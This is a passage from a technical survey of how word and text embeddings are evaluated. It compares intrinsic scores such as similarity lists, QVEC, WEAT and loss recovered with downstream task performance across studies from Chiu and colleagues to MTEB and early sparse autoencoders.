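The squared differences add up to 238, so

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\times 238}{9\,(9^2-1)} = 1-\frac{1428}{720}\approx -0.98$$

Someone who chose the set with the best MEN score would take the window of 25 and get a chunking score of .869. The average over all nine sets is .891, so picking one at random would do better. Chiu and colleagues say the same about six of the eight lists, because their correlations with all three tasks are negative. (The correlations printed for one of the six, Rare Word, duplicate another list's. Recomputed from the scores, its correlation with chunking is about −0.42, so the count stands.)

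SimLex-999 shows the opposite pattern, with scores that fall at every increase in window size, from .344 at a window of 1 to .271 at a window of 30. The nine windows therefore rank in the same order as they do on chunking, so rho is 1.00 for that task, compared with 0.98 for tagging and 0.85 for named entities. MTurk-771 is the only other list with positive correlations, at 0.27 to 0.37, but it would still be a poor guide, because a window of 1 is best on all three tasks and has the lowest MTurk-771 score.

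Chiu and colleagues attribute the pattern to what each window captures. In the sentence "Australian scientist discovers star with telescope", a window of 1 around "discovers" contains only the words directly beside it, "scientist" and "star", which mostly reflect its grammatical role as a verb between two nouns. A larger window adds "telescope", which reflects the topic. Small windows therefore tend to group words by function and large windows by topic. A tagger needs information about function. Grouping words by topic raises the score on MEN, where related pairs such as rain and storm have high ratings, and lowers it on SimLex-999.

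They tested this on the two halves of WordSim-353. The score on the related pairs rose from .543 with the smallest window to .651 with the largest, while the score on the similar pairs rose only from .747 to .778. The larger rise on the related pairs fits the explanation. But if similarity were all that mattered, the score on the similar pairs should have fallen, as it did on SimLex-999, so some of the pattern remains unexplained.

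Melamud, McClosky and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of Context Types and Dimensionality in Learning Word Embeddings*, found much the same for parsing, the task of working out how the words in a sentence depend on each other. They trained skip-gram on about 10 billion words, using either windows of 1, 5 and 10 or grammatically linked words as the context. The window of 10 was best on the relatedness half of WordSim-353, and the grammatical contexts were best on the similarity half and on SimLex-999. For parsing, the grammatical contexts and the window of 1 were among the best, and the large windows were worst. They found it hard to say which context was best on three other tasks. For sentiment, the best single context type changed each time they lengthened the vectors.

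### A curve with nine points

A correlation of −0.98 over nine sets is weaker evidence than it appears, because the sets form a single series of increasing window size. Any two quantities that change steadily as the window grows will have a rank correlation close to 1 or −1. Ranking the nine sets by window size alone, smallest first, would give a correlation with chunking of exactly 1.00 without any word test. Chiu and colleagues therefore established roughly one fact per list and one per task, namely whether the score tends to rise or fall as the window grows. The 24 correlations between eight lists and three tasks combine those facts and should not count as separate findings.

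Ranks also don't show how large the differences are. On named entities, the windows of 2, 4, 5 and 8 score between .8473 and .8475, and Chiu and colleagues give no estimate of how much a score varies between training runs. The order of those four is almost certainly meaningless, yet it affects rho as much as any other part of the ranking. The extremes differ enough to matter. Choosing the window by its MEN score instead of its task score would lower the task score by about 4.5 points on chunking and a little over 1 point on each of the other two tasks. Tagging errors would rise from 3.1% of words to 4.4%.

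The experiment does refute the claim that a similarity list will rank any set of vectors in the same order as any task would, since one clear counterexample is enough. The paper's title claims more than this, and some later readers have claimed more still. *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019) cites it for the statement that similarity and analogy tests have no correlation with downstream performance, but several of the correlations that Chiu and colleagues reported have absolute values close to 1.

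The good result for SimLex-999 is just as narrow. It shows that scores on the list change with window size in the same direction as scores on three labelling tasks. The experiment could not test whether the list is useful for choosing between two different methods, or between two sets of vectors trained with the same window.

Chiu, Crichton and colleagues, in *How to Train good Word Embeddings for Biomedical NLP*, also found that window size had contradictory effects on intrinsic and extrinsic scores. Text classification may be less sensitive to window size. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Existing Word Embedding Approaches* (2023) found no significant difference between three window sizes on classification tasks; if anything, larger windows did slightly better.

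### The same tests on other collections of vectors

Tsvetkov, Faruqui and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of Word Vector Representations by Subspace Alignment*, were proposing an intrinsic score of their own, called QVEC, and computed the correlations of ordinary similarity lists for comparison. They used 21 sets of vectors with 300 numbers each, all trained on a billion words of Wikipedia. Fifteen came from running five variants of word2vec three times each. The rest were GloVe, a compressed PMI table, and versions of these two that had been adjusted with a thesaurus or a database of paraphrases. *Correlation-based Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vector Representations*, from the same group, added two grammatical tasks the following year. Pearson's correlations between the lists and the tasks were as follows:

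| Task | WordSim-353 | MEN | SimLex-999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting newsgroup posts by topic | .55 | .76 | .56 |
| Detecting metaphors | .25 | .49 | .44 |
| Sentiment | .46 | .55 | .51 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | −.38 | −.32 | .20 |
| Parsing | .68 | .51 | −.21 |

MEN is a fairly good guide to topic classification, with a correlation of 0.76, but its correlation with tagging is −0.32. With 21 sets, the usual approximation gives a range for the true value of about 0.49 to 0.90 for topic classification and about −0.66 to 0.13 for tagging. These ranges are somewhat too narrow, because three runs of the same method are not independent, but they are far enough apart to suggest that MEN's value as a proxy depends on the task. The sign of the tagging correlation is uncertain. The SimLex-999 correlations for grammatical tasks, 0.20 for tagging and −0.21 for parsing, could each be zero, and neither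 resembles the near-perfect correlations that Chiu and colleagues found.

The relationship between word-similarity scores and parsing performance also varies between collections of vectors. Among these 21 sets, good parsing goes with high scores on WordSim-353, a list that rewards relatedness. But in Melamud and colleagues' comparison of windows and grammatical contexts, the vectors that scored worst on related pairs were among the best for parsing. *Massively Multilingual Word Embeddings* (2016), which compared 17 sets covering English, Italian and Danish, found a correlation of 0.007 between cross-lingual word similarity and parsing, and of 0.386 between the same test and document classification. The parsers, languages and word lists also differ, so the disagreement can't be attributed entirely to the collection of vectors.

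Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) made a cleaner comparison in *Evaluating Word Embedding Models*. They argued that the conclusion of Chiu and colleagues might be biased, because people in practice rarely choose between vectors that differ only in window size. So they trained vectors with six methods (skip-gram, CBOW, GloVe and three newer ones) on the same 2010 copy of Wikipedia, mostly with default settings. For the three labelling tasks, they used the same data and network as Chiu and colleagues.

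On MEN, the six methods rank in the order skip-gram, ngram2vec, Dict2vec, FastText, CBOW, GloVe. On chunking, skip-gram and ngram2vec swap places, as do Dict2vec and FastText, so the squared rank differences add up to 4 and Spearman's rho is 0.89. In the table below, the figures for Wang and colleagues are rank correlations calculated this way from their scores, and the bottom row gives Pearson's correlations.

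| Vectors compared | MEN, chunking | SimLex-999, chunking | MEN, tagging | SimLex-999, tagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine windows (Chiu and colleagues) | −.98 | 1.00 | −.97 | .98 |
| Six methods (Wang and colleagues) | .89 | .71 | .71 | .26 |
| 21 sets (*Correlation-based Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vector Representations*) | – | – | −.32 | .20 |

The top two rows use the same word lists, task data and network. In the first row, MEN scores have an almost perfect negative correlation with chunking performance. In the second, they predict chunking performance well, and they predict performance on both tasks better than SimLex-999 scores do.

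A plausible explanation is that the two collections vary in different ways. Widening a skip-gram window trades one kind of information for another, so scores on a word test and a task that depend on different kinds will move in opposite directions. Switching from a weaker method to a stronger one may improve both kinds at once, so almost any two scores will rise together. The experiment by Schnabel and colleagues includes an extreme case of a weak method, random projection. A similarity list could therefore help researchers reject a bad method but still lead them to choose the wrong settings for a good one.

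Six methods are too few to rely on, however, and Wang and colleagues found lower agreement when they compared more. They added two ready-made sets and an adjusted copy of each of the eight, for sixteen in all. No intrinsic test correlated highly with any of the three labelling tasks across the sixteen. Analogy scores had the strongest correlation with sentiment, and similarity scores were more closely related to machine translation performance.

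*Just Rank* (Wang, Kuo and Li, 2022) made a larger comparison of 38 sets of word vectors, using nine similarity lists and ten tasks that involve classifying sentences or pairs of sentences. All ninety rank correlations between list scores and task scores were positive, ranging from 0.02 to 0.82. The correlations for MEN alone ranged from 0.02, for telling subjective sentences from objective ones, to 0.71, for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Rare Word predicted task performance best overall, although two of the three researchers had helped to dismiss it in the 2019 study as unsuitable for general use. Half of the 38 sets were mathematically adjusted copies of the other half, and the adjustment tends to raise similarity scores without improving task performance. Including the copies probably lowered the correlations, which is another way the choice of vectors affects how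 well a test appears to predict task performance.

### The model that uses the vectors

Wang and colleagues (2019) also tested how much the task model matters. They kept the vectors frozen and classified the same film reviews with an LSTM, which processes a review in order and can link distant words, and with a convolutional network, which detects short patterns. CBOW ranked first of the six methods in the LSTM (86.93% accuracy) but second to last in the convolutional network. Dict2vec ranked last in the LSTM (62.71%) but second in the convolutional network (88.94%).

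The two sets of results have a rank correlation of −0.2 across all six methods, so no intrinsic score could predict both well. The LSTM may have been undertrained, since some of its scores are very low and each network went through the reviews only five times. If so, the results would be a less reliable standard for judging word tests.

A task model can also reduce the differences between vectors by changing them. Chiu and colleagues froze their vectors, but many systems fine-tune them, which means adjusting the learned vectors further while training on the task. Qu, Ferraro and colleagues (2015), in *Big Data Small Data, In Domain Out-of Domain, Known Word Unknown Word*, tried both approaches on four labelling tasks. Frozen GloVe vectors did significantly worse than frozen skip-gram vectors on tagging and named entities, and fine-tuning narrowed the gap. Fine-tuning made skip-gram vectors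 worse on the test data, although they improved on the data used for tuning, so some of the adjustment was overfitting. Fine-tuning also often hurt performance when the test text came from a different source than the training text.

This suggests that the drop in performance at large windows might have been smaller if Chiu and colleagues had let the vectors change, though it would not necessarily have disappeared. The parser that Melamud and colleagues used does adjust its initial vectors, and small windows still performed better. With 50-dimensional vectors, though, the best single type of context scored only 0.5 points higher than the average type (88.9 versus 88.4).

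A later study, *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Evaluation of Czech Sentence Embeddings* (2025), compared models that turn a Czech sentence into a vector, and tested how well they could judge the quality of machine translations. Before fine-tuning, the models' results on this task aligned closely with their intrinsic scores. After fine-tuning, two models that had done poorly on the intrinsic tests, XLM-R and FERNET, became the best. The early leader, SimCSE, may have fallen behind because it had already been optimised to tell similar sentences from dissimilar ones and had less room to adapt. Intrinsic tests measure the vectors before fine-tuning, which can change them enough to outweigh the original differences between models.

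Qu and colleagues also tuned the window size and vector length separately for each task. They then found little difference between four popular kinds of word vector, and none was consistently best. They included Brown clustering, a 1992 method that sorts words into a hierarchy of classes. It was often as good as the vectors, and it had the best chunking score, .938, on text from the same source as the training data. A comparison based on cosine similarity would have left it out, because it produces no vectors.

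The amount of labelled data for the task made more difference. With 932 training examples for named entities, skip-gram vectors improved on a system that treated every word as a separate symbol by 11.7%. The advantage shrank as the training set grew, and on chunking there was little difference at any size. The same gap in intrinsic quality between two sets of vectors can therefore matter a lot with a few hundred labelled sentences and hardly at all with forty thousand.

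## Three responses: a better proxy, a suite of tasks, a profile of properties

Researchers responded to the failures of similarity tests in three ways. Some looked for another intrinsic score that tracked task performance more closely. Others tried to make it easy to run a whole set of tasks. A few doubted that word vectors have a general quality to measure, and proposed describing them one property at a time.

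### A better proxy

Tsvetkov and colleagues based their score, QVEC, on the idea that good vectors should contain the distinctions that linguists have recorded by hand. They used texts in which annotators had marked each word's sense from the dictionary database WordNet. WordNet sorts senses into 41 broad categories, 26 for nouns (such as animal and food) and 15 for verbs (such as motion). For each of 4,199 nouns and verbs, they calculated the fraction of its occurrences that fall in each category. "Duck" gets 0.31 for animal and 0.69 for motion, while "chicken" gets 0.33 for animal and 0.67 for food.

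This gives a table with a row for each word and 41 columns. A set of word vectors is another such table, with perhaps 300 columns. To compute QVEC, one takes the first column of the vectors, correlates it with each of the 41 category columns, and matches it to the category with the highest correlation. One then does the same for the other 299 columns and adds up the 300 correlations:

$$\mathrm{QVEC}=\sum_{i=1}^{D}\max_{j}\; r(x_i,s_j)$$

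Here $x_i$ is column $i$ of the vectors, $s_j$ is the column for category $j$, $D$ is the number of columns in the vectors, and $r$ is Pearson's correlation. Several columns may match the same category, so the formula doesn't measure whether the vectors cover all 41 categories.

Most of the matches are weak. The highest score for vectors of 300 numbers was 42.1, an average correlation of 0.14 per column. Yet across the 21 sets of vectors described earlier, QVEC scores had a correlation of 0.88 with sentiment accuracy, much higher than any of the similarity lists. The correlation was 0.75 for detecting metaphors and 0.74 for sorting newsgroup posts, where MEN did equally well.

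The individual scores make the sentiment result less impressive. Tsvetkov and colleagues list them for one set of vectors per method:

| Vectors | QVEC | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, adjusted with WordNet | 42.1 | 79.6 |
| CBOW with attention | 40.8 | 80.1 |
| Structured skip-gram | 40.5 | 81.2 |
| CBOW | 40.3 | between 80.5 and 81.2 |
| GloVe, adjusted with paraphrases | 39.2 | 79.7 |
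| Skip-gram | 35.9 | 80.5 |
| GloVe | 34.4 | 79.4 |
| Compressed PMI table, adjusted with WordNet | 29.4 | 77.5 |
| Compressed PMI table, adjusted with paraphrases | 28.4 | 77.3 |
| CWindow | 28.1 | 76.2 |
| Compressed PMI table | 19.7 | 76.9 |

(The paper prints 90.0 as CBOW's sentiment score, evidently a misprint, because its own ranking places CBOW between structured skip-gram and skip-gram.)

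Four methods do badly on both measures and seven do well on both, which is enough to produce a high correlation. Within the better seven, the rank correlation is only 0.18. The set of vectors with the best QVEC score ranks sixth for sentiment. That set is GloVe adjusted with WordNet, which is also the source of QVEC's categories. The adjustment raised GloVe's QVEC score by 7.7 points but its sentiment accuracy by only 0.2.

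QVEC also depends on the directions of the vectors' axes, which are generally arbitrary. Suppose a set of vectors has two columns, one identical to the animal category and the other to the motion category, and the two categories are uncorrelated and have equal variance. QVEC is then 1 + 1 = 2. Rotating the space by 45 degrees mixes the columns equally, so each has a correlation of at most 0.71 with any one category, and QVEC drops to 1.41. The rotation changes no distances or cosines, and a linear classifier could still recover both categories perfectly.

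Another problem is that QVEC scores depend on vector length. Copying every column would double the score without adding information, so Tsvetkov and colleagues compare only vectors of equal length. Even then, QVEC's rank correlation with sentiment results is 0.32 for vectors with 50 dimensions, 0.78 for 300 and 0.60 for 1,000. Gladkova and Drozd (2016), in *Intrinsic Evaluations of Word Embeddings*, suggest that each dimension of a short vector has to represent several properties, which QVEC can't capture because it matches each dimension to only one category.

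*Correlation-based Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vector Representations* repaired both faults with a version called QVEC-CCA. It uses canonical correlation analysis, which looks for the weighted mix of vector columns and the weighted mix of category columns that correlate most highly with each other:

$$\text{QVEC-CCA}=\max_{v,\,w}\; r(X^{\top}v,\;S^{\top}w)$$

The rows of $X$ are the vectors' dimensions, the rows of $S$ are the categories, and $v$ and $w$ contain the weights. In the rotation example, a weighted sum of the two rotated columns recovers the animal category exactly, so the score is 1 both before and after the rotation. Adding copies of existing columns doesn't change the score either.

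But QVEC-CCA counts only the best pair of mixes. Adding up the 26 noun columns gives the share of a word's uses that are nouns, so vectors that only distinguished nouns from verbs could get a perfect score. Real vectors are never this extreme, and QVEC-CCA did slightly better than QVEC on two of the three tasks about meaning. Its correlations with task performance were 0.93 for sentiment, 0.77 for newsgroup posts and 0.73 for metaphors.

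For grammatical tasks, the same researchers replaced the word-sense categories with 45 part-of-speech tags. QVEC and QVEC-CCA each had a correlation of only 0.23 with tagging performance, which is surprisingly low for scores built from tags. With 21 sets of vectors, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6. Perhaps a good tagger learns so much from the rest of the sentence that the choice of vectors makes little difference. QVEC-CCA had a higher correlation with parsing performance, at 0.50, and adding the word-sense categories to the tags raised this to 0.63, still slightly below the correlation for WordSim-353. The paper calls QVEC-CCA an effective proxy for both semantic and syntactic tasks, but the tagging result does not support this.

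### A suite of tasks

If no quick score reliably predicts task performance, researchers can make the tasks themselves quicker to run. *Evaluating Word Embeddings Using a Representative Suite of Practical Tasks* (Nayak, Angeli and Manning, 2016) presented VecEval, a website that ran six tasks on any vectors a user uploaded. Three were labelling tasks: part-of-speech tagging, chunking and named entity recognition. The other three were judging whether sentences from film reviews are positive, sorting questions by type, and deciding whether one phrase follows from another.

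Nayak and colleagues chose simple task models. The labelling tasks use a small network that takes a few words at a time, and the rest use an LSTM that takes whole sentences or phrases. None of these models was among the best for its task, but comparing vectors requires only relative scores, and a full evaluation took a few hours. Simple models also have fewer settings to tune, which matters because settings tuned with one set of vectors may favour that set. For the same reason, VecEval uses one group of settings for all labelling tasks and another for everything else. Nayak and colleagues also expected users to train their vectors on the same 2008 copy of Wikipedia.

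VecEval runs each task twice. With frozen vectors, the score reflects the information already in them. With fine-tuning, it reflects how good a starting point they are. To put the tasks on a common scale, VecEval reports how much of a baseline's error the new vectors remove:

$$\text{error reduction}=\frac{e_{\text{baseline}}-e_{\text{new}}}{e_{\text{baseline}}}$$

The baseline vectors come from a compressed table of pointwise mutual information. Raising tagging accuracy from 97% to 98% removes a third of the errors, while raising sentiment accuracy from 80% to 81% removes a twentieth. A plain average of accuracies would count the two gains equally.

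The main argument for VecEval is that researchers adjust their methods to raise whatever score everyone reports, so the field benefits if that score measures something close to what people want. Nayak and colleagues expect gains on their six tasks to carry over to real applications more often than gains on word similarity do. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The paper's sample report, for an anonymous set of vectors, uses invented numbers to show the format, so it provides no evidence about any real vectors.

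A suite also leaves open how to combine its results. Bakarov (2018), in *A Survey of Word Embeddings Evaluation Methods*, argued that extrinsic tests cannot yield a global score because results on different tasks don't correlate. Bakarov's evidence is the comparison by Schnabel and colleagues, which had only two tasks. If results on other tasks don't correlate either, the average of six tasks mostly reflects which six were picked. VecEval reduces this problem by reporting each task's score alongside the average.

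### A profile of properties

Gladkova and Drozd objected to the search for a single number. They observed that similarity ratings, and QVEC too, give higher scores to vectors that match categories people already use. In WordSim-353, money and dollar score 8.42 but tiger and mammal score 6.85, though both pairs consist of a general term and an example of it, and no theory determines which pair should be closer. Whether "apple" should be nearer to "computer" or to "pear" also has no right answer, because it depends on the training text. They proposed reporting the characteristics of a set of vectors instead, such as how much word frequency affects the vectors, how well they represent rare words, and which relations between words they favour. They also warned that a low score may only mean that the test failed to detect information the vectors contain. They argued from examples and did not measure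 whether such characteristics predict anything.

*Intrinsic Subspace Evaluation of Word Embedding Representations* tested properties one at a time using invented languages with known right answers. In one language, some words occur only between a and b, in either order. Other words also occur between two a's or between two b's. Both kinds have an a on each side half the time, so separate counts of left and right neighbours can't distinguish them. A classifier trained on PMI vectors, which are built from such counts, got two of the four test words right, no better than chance. It got all four right with four of the five kinds of learned vector, but failed with the fifth, CBOW, which adds its context words together. The experiment is tiny, but it identifies a cause, which a correlation across ready-made vectors can't do.

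Rogers, Hosur Ananthakrishna and Rumshisky (2018) carried out the programme on a large scale in *What's in Your Embedding, And How It Predicts Task Performance*. They used 60 sets of vectors, made by training GloVe, CBOW and skip-gram with four types of context and five vector lengths. For each of 908 English words, they took the 1,000 nearest neighbours in each set and used dictionaries, lists of word associations and counts from the training text to record, for example, whether each neighbour was a synonym, had the same part of speech or was rare. From this they computed 21 properties of each set, then correlated them with scores on eight tasks and on the usual word tests. They report the correlations for the nearest 100 neighbours.

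The tasks split into two groups. Vectors worked best for tagging, chunking and named entity recognition when a word's neighbours shared its part of speech, grammatical form, or stem and affixes. For the other five tasks, including sentiment analysis and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, vectors worked better when words had many neighbours related in meaning, such as synonyms. Similarity and analogy scores correlated with performance on these five tasks but had little relation to performance on the three labelling tasks. This helps explain why earlier studies disagreed, since Chiu and colleagues had tested only labelling tasks. It also partly supports Bakarov, because scores in one group correlated only weakly with scores in the other.

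Vectors seemed to do better across tasks when they had more uncommon words as neighbours. Misspelled neighbours also seemed to help, perhaps because the vectors could then cope with misspelled input. Having more specific terms as neighbours (such as "dog" for "animal") was among the least useful properties, although one would expect it to help in judging whether one sentence follows from another.

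A profile can still mislead. Rogers and colleagues compare one set from each method, with the same context type and 500 numbers per vector:

| | CBOW | GloVe | Skip-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours with the same part of speech | 30.1 | 35.5 | 31.7 |
| Uncommon words as neighbours | 94.8 | 66.5 | 96.1 |
| Neighbours that never occur near the word | 89.0 | 67.9 | 90.3 |
| Tagging score | 87.7 | 83.8 | 87.9 |
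| Chunking score | 77.5 | 66.1 | 78.2 |

GloVe has the most neighbours with the same part of speech but is by far the worst at tagging and chunking. Rogers and colleagues conclude that a task needs a combination of properties. They suggest that skip-gram's strength is bringing together related words that are rare or never appear side by side. Using the profile to choose vectors for a tagger would require weighing these properties against one another, and the study gives no formula for that.

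Despite the paper's title, the study reports correlations and does not test predictions on new vectors. Its 21 properties and eight tasks give 168 correlations, some of which will look strong by chance. The 60 sets of vectors come from only 12 combinations of method and context, at five lengths each. Rogers and colleagues also caution that training the same method again can give a word quite different neighbours, and they had only one run of each set. Still, a few chance correlations are unlikely to explain a split as broad as the one between labelling tasks and the rest.

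### Contextual models and larger suites

The argument over static vectors ended without anyone finding a test that picked the best vectors for every task. From 2018, contextual models such as BERT, which compute a new vector for every occurrence of a word, replaced static vectors in most applications. People commonly fine-tuned the whole model for each task. They no longer had to choose a fixed table of vectors before building the application, so scoring such tables lost much of its purpose.

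Suites of tasks remained in use longer than the vectors they were made to evaluate. SentEval, a toolkit from 2018, trains simple classifiers on frozen sentence vectors. GLUE, from the same year, covers nine language-understanding tasks and allows fine-tuning, so its scores depend as much on how well a model adapts as on the representation it starts with.

Fixed vectors came back into use with text embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector. *HUME* (2025) traces the development from static vectors through contextual models to these specialised ones. A search engine can compute the vectors for millions of documents once and compare each new query with them, as long as the vectors stay the same. Someone building such an engine faces much the same choice as someone choosing word vectors in 2015.

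Most researchers now consult the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). Before MTEB, researchers typically tested embeddings on a few datasets from one kind of task, according to *Understanding the Influence of Synthetic Data for Text Embedders* (2025). *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization* (2026) describes MTEB as 58 datasets in eight categories, including classification, clustering and retrieval (finding the documents that answer a query). Another category is the old similarity test with sentences in place of words, so MTEB's total mixes intrinsic and extrinsic scores.

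The total also depends on the averaging method. MTEB reports both the mean over all tasks and the mean over category averages (*Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings*, 2026). If a suite had nine retrieval datasets and one summarisation dataset, summarisation would make up a tenth of the first mean but half of the second. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found that six underlying abilities best accounted for the pattern of scores on the MTEB leaderboard, so two models with the same average could have quite different strengths.

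Recent evidence on whether a high MTEB score carries over to other uses is mixed. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *LMEB*, built 193 retrieval tasks like those an AI assistant's memory has to handle, such as finding what a user said several conversations ago. Across 15 popular embedding models, scores on these tasks had little or no correlation with MTEB scores. Fifteen models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and because all are serious contenders, the comparison doesn't test whether MTEB can identify bad models. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) tested models on altered versions of benchmark texts. Four models lost between 5 and 8 points on average but kept their order. In another comparison, two models that had been 0.6 points apart switched order. A lead of several points thus seems more likely to hold when the texts change than a lead of less than one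 point.

Another weakness of public tests is that developers can see them. *Introducing RTEB*, the announcement of a retrieval benchmark, reports that repeated testing on the same public datasets opens a gap between a model's scores and its performance on new data. RTEB's creators therefore kept some datasets private, though according to MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual* page, the maintainers have temporarily removed the column of private results. InfoQ (2025) reported that Tom Aarsen, one of the creators, called tests on one's own data the "be-all-end-all" but noted that not everyone has such data ready. All this evidence compares benchmarks with other benchmarks, so it does not show how well MTEB predicts the success of a finished product.

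Suites also now take a lot of computation to run. *MMTEB* (2025) expanded MTEB to over 500 tasks in more than 250 languages, and researchers have started looking for proxies again, now for the suites themselves. In *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) took pairs of texts from five MTEB datasets, such as a question and its answer, and measured how many of their ten nearest neighbours the two texts in each pair had in common. Across 25 models, this overlap had rank correlations of about 0.88 to 0.97 with scores on matching translated sentences. On a test with sentences that contradict each other, the correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.49, depending on the language and on whether the models received an instruction with the text.

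A measure of how much the difference between paired texts is concentrated in a few directions did better on the contradictions in English, French and Italian. But its correlation with question answering in Bulgarian was only 0.29, while neighbour overlap reached 0.93. The choice of proxy still depends on the task, as it did for QVEC. Neighbour overlap is also close to what a matching task measures, which probably explains some of its success there.

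### The same question about bias

Researchers also used intrinsic scores to judge whether they had removed social prejudice from word vectors. The most common is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It takes two groups of target words, $X$ and $Y$, such as career words and family words, and two groups of attribute words, $A$ and $B$, such as male words and female words. For each target word $w$, it computes

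$$s(w)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

WEAT then compares the values for $X$ with those for $Y$. A large difference means that career words lie closer to male words than family words do. People who reduced this difference expected applications to become fairer. But when Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues wrote *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), they knew of no study that had tested this.

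They tested it by making many versions of the same vectors, some less biased than the original and some more biased. To do this, they either removed part of the training text, such as sentences that fit a stereotype, or moved word vectors closer together or further apart after training. They then put each version, frozen, into an application and measured how much its performance differed between groups. One application worked out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", a biased system may link "she" to the nurse. The other application detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets.

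Across hundreds of trained models, WEAT showed no consistent relationship with bias in the applications. The clearest result was a moderate positive correlation on the pronoun task for word2vec vectors. One would most expect agreement on that task, because it and WEAT both rely on common career words. But the correlation disappeared for fastText, which builds vectors partly from fragments of words, so changing one word affects others.

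The results for English hate speech depended on how Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues varied the vectors. For the share of hateful tweets that the system caught, the correlation was moderately positive when they adjusted finished vectors but moderately negative when they changed the training text. The pooled results showed no relationship. Correlations for similarity tests had similarly changed sign between collections of vectors.

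Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concluded that WEAT should not be used to measure progress in removing bias, and recommended testing applications directly. They still consider it useful for describing bias in human texts, which requires only the property claim. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues later repeated the comparison on 19 contextual models in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, and found that the two kinds of fairness score do not necessarily correlate in those models either.

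## How sparse autoencoders were first judged: sparsity, reconstruction and explanations

Similarity and analogy tests don't check whether the individual numbers in a word vector mean anything. In the 2010s, a few researchers tried to build word vectors whose numbers a person could interpret, using nearly the same method as today's sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They tested these vectors with people and on tasks, which most early work on SAEs did not do.

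### Sparse word vectors

Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, took four existing sets of word vectors and rewrote each vector $x_i$ as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary $D$. They looked for the dictionary and the coefficients $a_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_i\left(\lVert x_i-Da_i\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert a_i\rVert_1\right)+\tau\lVert D\rVert_2^2$$

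The part in brackets is the training loss of a basic SAE, and the last term keeps the dictionary's entries small. An SAE trains an encoder to compute the coefficients, whereas this method, called sparse coding, solves for each word's coefficients directly. These coefficients then serve as the word's new vector. This turned vectors of 300 numbers into vectors of 3,000 numbers, more than 90% of which were zero.

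A word intrusion test checked whether people could understand a dimension. Each question showed a judge the four words with the highest values on one dimension, plus an intruder that ranks low on that dimension but high on another. The judge had to pick the intruder, which is "identity" in "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity". Three judges averaged 57% on the original vectors and 71% on the sparse ones, compared with 20% for guessing.

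For all four sets of vectors, the sparse versions also did better on six classification tasks. The average gain was 4.2 points, including SimLex-999, where two of the four sets got slightly worse. Sparsity alone doesn't explain this gain. When Faruqui and colleagues made the vectors sparse without making them longer, the average score fell from 71.0 to 69.8 with one method and 69.0 with another.

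Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, replaced sparse coding with an actual sparse autoencoder, which had 1,000 units. They compared the two methods on GloVe and word2vec vectors. In the table below, the task column averages their accuracies on six classification tasks, and all figures are percentages:

| Vectors | Intruder found | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, original | 23.0 | 79.0 |
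| GloVe, sparse coding | 28.2 | 81.1 |
| GloVe, SPINE | 68.4 | 82.1 |
| word2vec, original | 26.1 | 81.4 |
| word2vec, sparse coding | 41.8 | 83.3 |
| word2vec, SPINE | 74.8 | 81.9 |

SPINE's dimensions are far easier to interpret than the others, but its effect on task performance is mixed. With word2vec, switching from sparse coding to SPINE raises the intrusion score by 33 points and lowers average task accuracy by 1.4 points. Using 2,000 or more units made the dimensions even more interpretable but severely reduced task performance. In the extreme case, where every word has its own unit, each dimension is perfectly clear, but the vectors no longer capture any similarity between words.

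Sparse coding scored 71% on word intrusion in the 2015 paper but only 28% and 42% here. The vectors and judges differed, but much of the gap may come from the choice of dimensions. Faruqui and colleagues tested the 25 dimensions in each set whose values varied most, while Subramanian and colleagues tested 300 chosen at random.

### Loss recovered

Researchers could test sparse word vectors on existing tasks that took word vectors as input. Testing SAEs directly would require a list of the language model's true features, and no such list exists. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) point out in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* that finding those features is the reason for training SAEs.

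Inspecting every latent by hand soon became impractical too, so researchers needed scores that a computer could produce without labels. In October 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reported interpretable features extracted from a one-layer language model, more than 4,000 of them from 512 neurons according to Anthropic's summary of the paper. Eight months later, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) described an SAE for GPT-4 with 16 million latents.

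Reconstruction error is one such score, but it treats all errors of the same size alike, even if some matter much more to the model. Loss recovered measures the effect on the model's predictions. The researcher replaces the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions and lets the rest of the model run as usual. The model's loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to each token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. Let $H_{\text{orig}}$ be the loss with the original activations, $H_{\text{SAE}}$ the loss with the reconstructions, and $H_0$ the loss with the activations set to zero. Then

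$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{H_0-H_{\text{SAE}}}{H_0-H_{\text{orig}}}$$

If these losses are 3.0, 3.2 and 10.0, the SAE recovers (10.0 − 3.2)/(10.0 − 3.0) = 6.8/7.0, or about 0.97.

Despite this high score, a rise of 0.2 in the loss means that the model typically gives the correct token about 18% less probability. An SAE that raised the loss twice as much, to 3.4, would still score 0.94. The scores are high because setting a whole layer to zero is so destructive that almost any reconstruction is better. If the researcher instead replaced each activation with the average activation, and this gave a loss of 5.0, the same two SAEs would score 0.90 and 0.80.

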